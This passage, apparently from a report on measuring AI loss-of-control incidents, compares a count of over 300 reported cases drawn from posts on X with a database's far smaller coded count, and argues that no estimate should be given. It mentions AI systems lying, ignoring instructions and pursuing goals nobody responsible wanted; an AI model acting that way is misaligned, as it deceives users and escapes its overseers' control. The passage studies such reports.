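Other sources give very different counts. AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*, a summary of a news report, gives more than 300 cases for July alone, from a project called the Loss of Control Observatory that monitors users' posts on X. These cases include lying and ignoring instructions, so the definition is much wider than misaligned goal pursuit, and people who post on X have reasons to exaggerate. The gap between this count and the at most eight incidents in the database's coded collection comes mostly from different sources and thresholds. Mengesha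 and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. On present evidence, giving no estimate is the right choice for the number of incidents in which an AI system pursued a goal that nobody responsible wanted.
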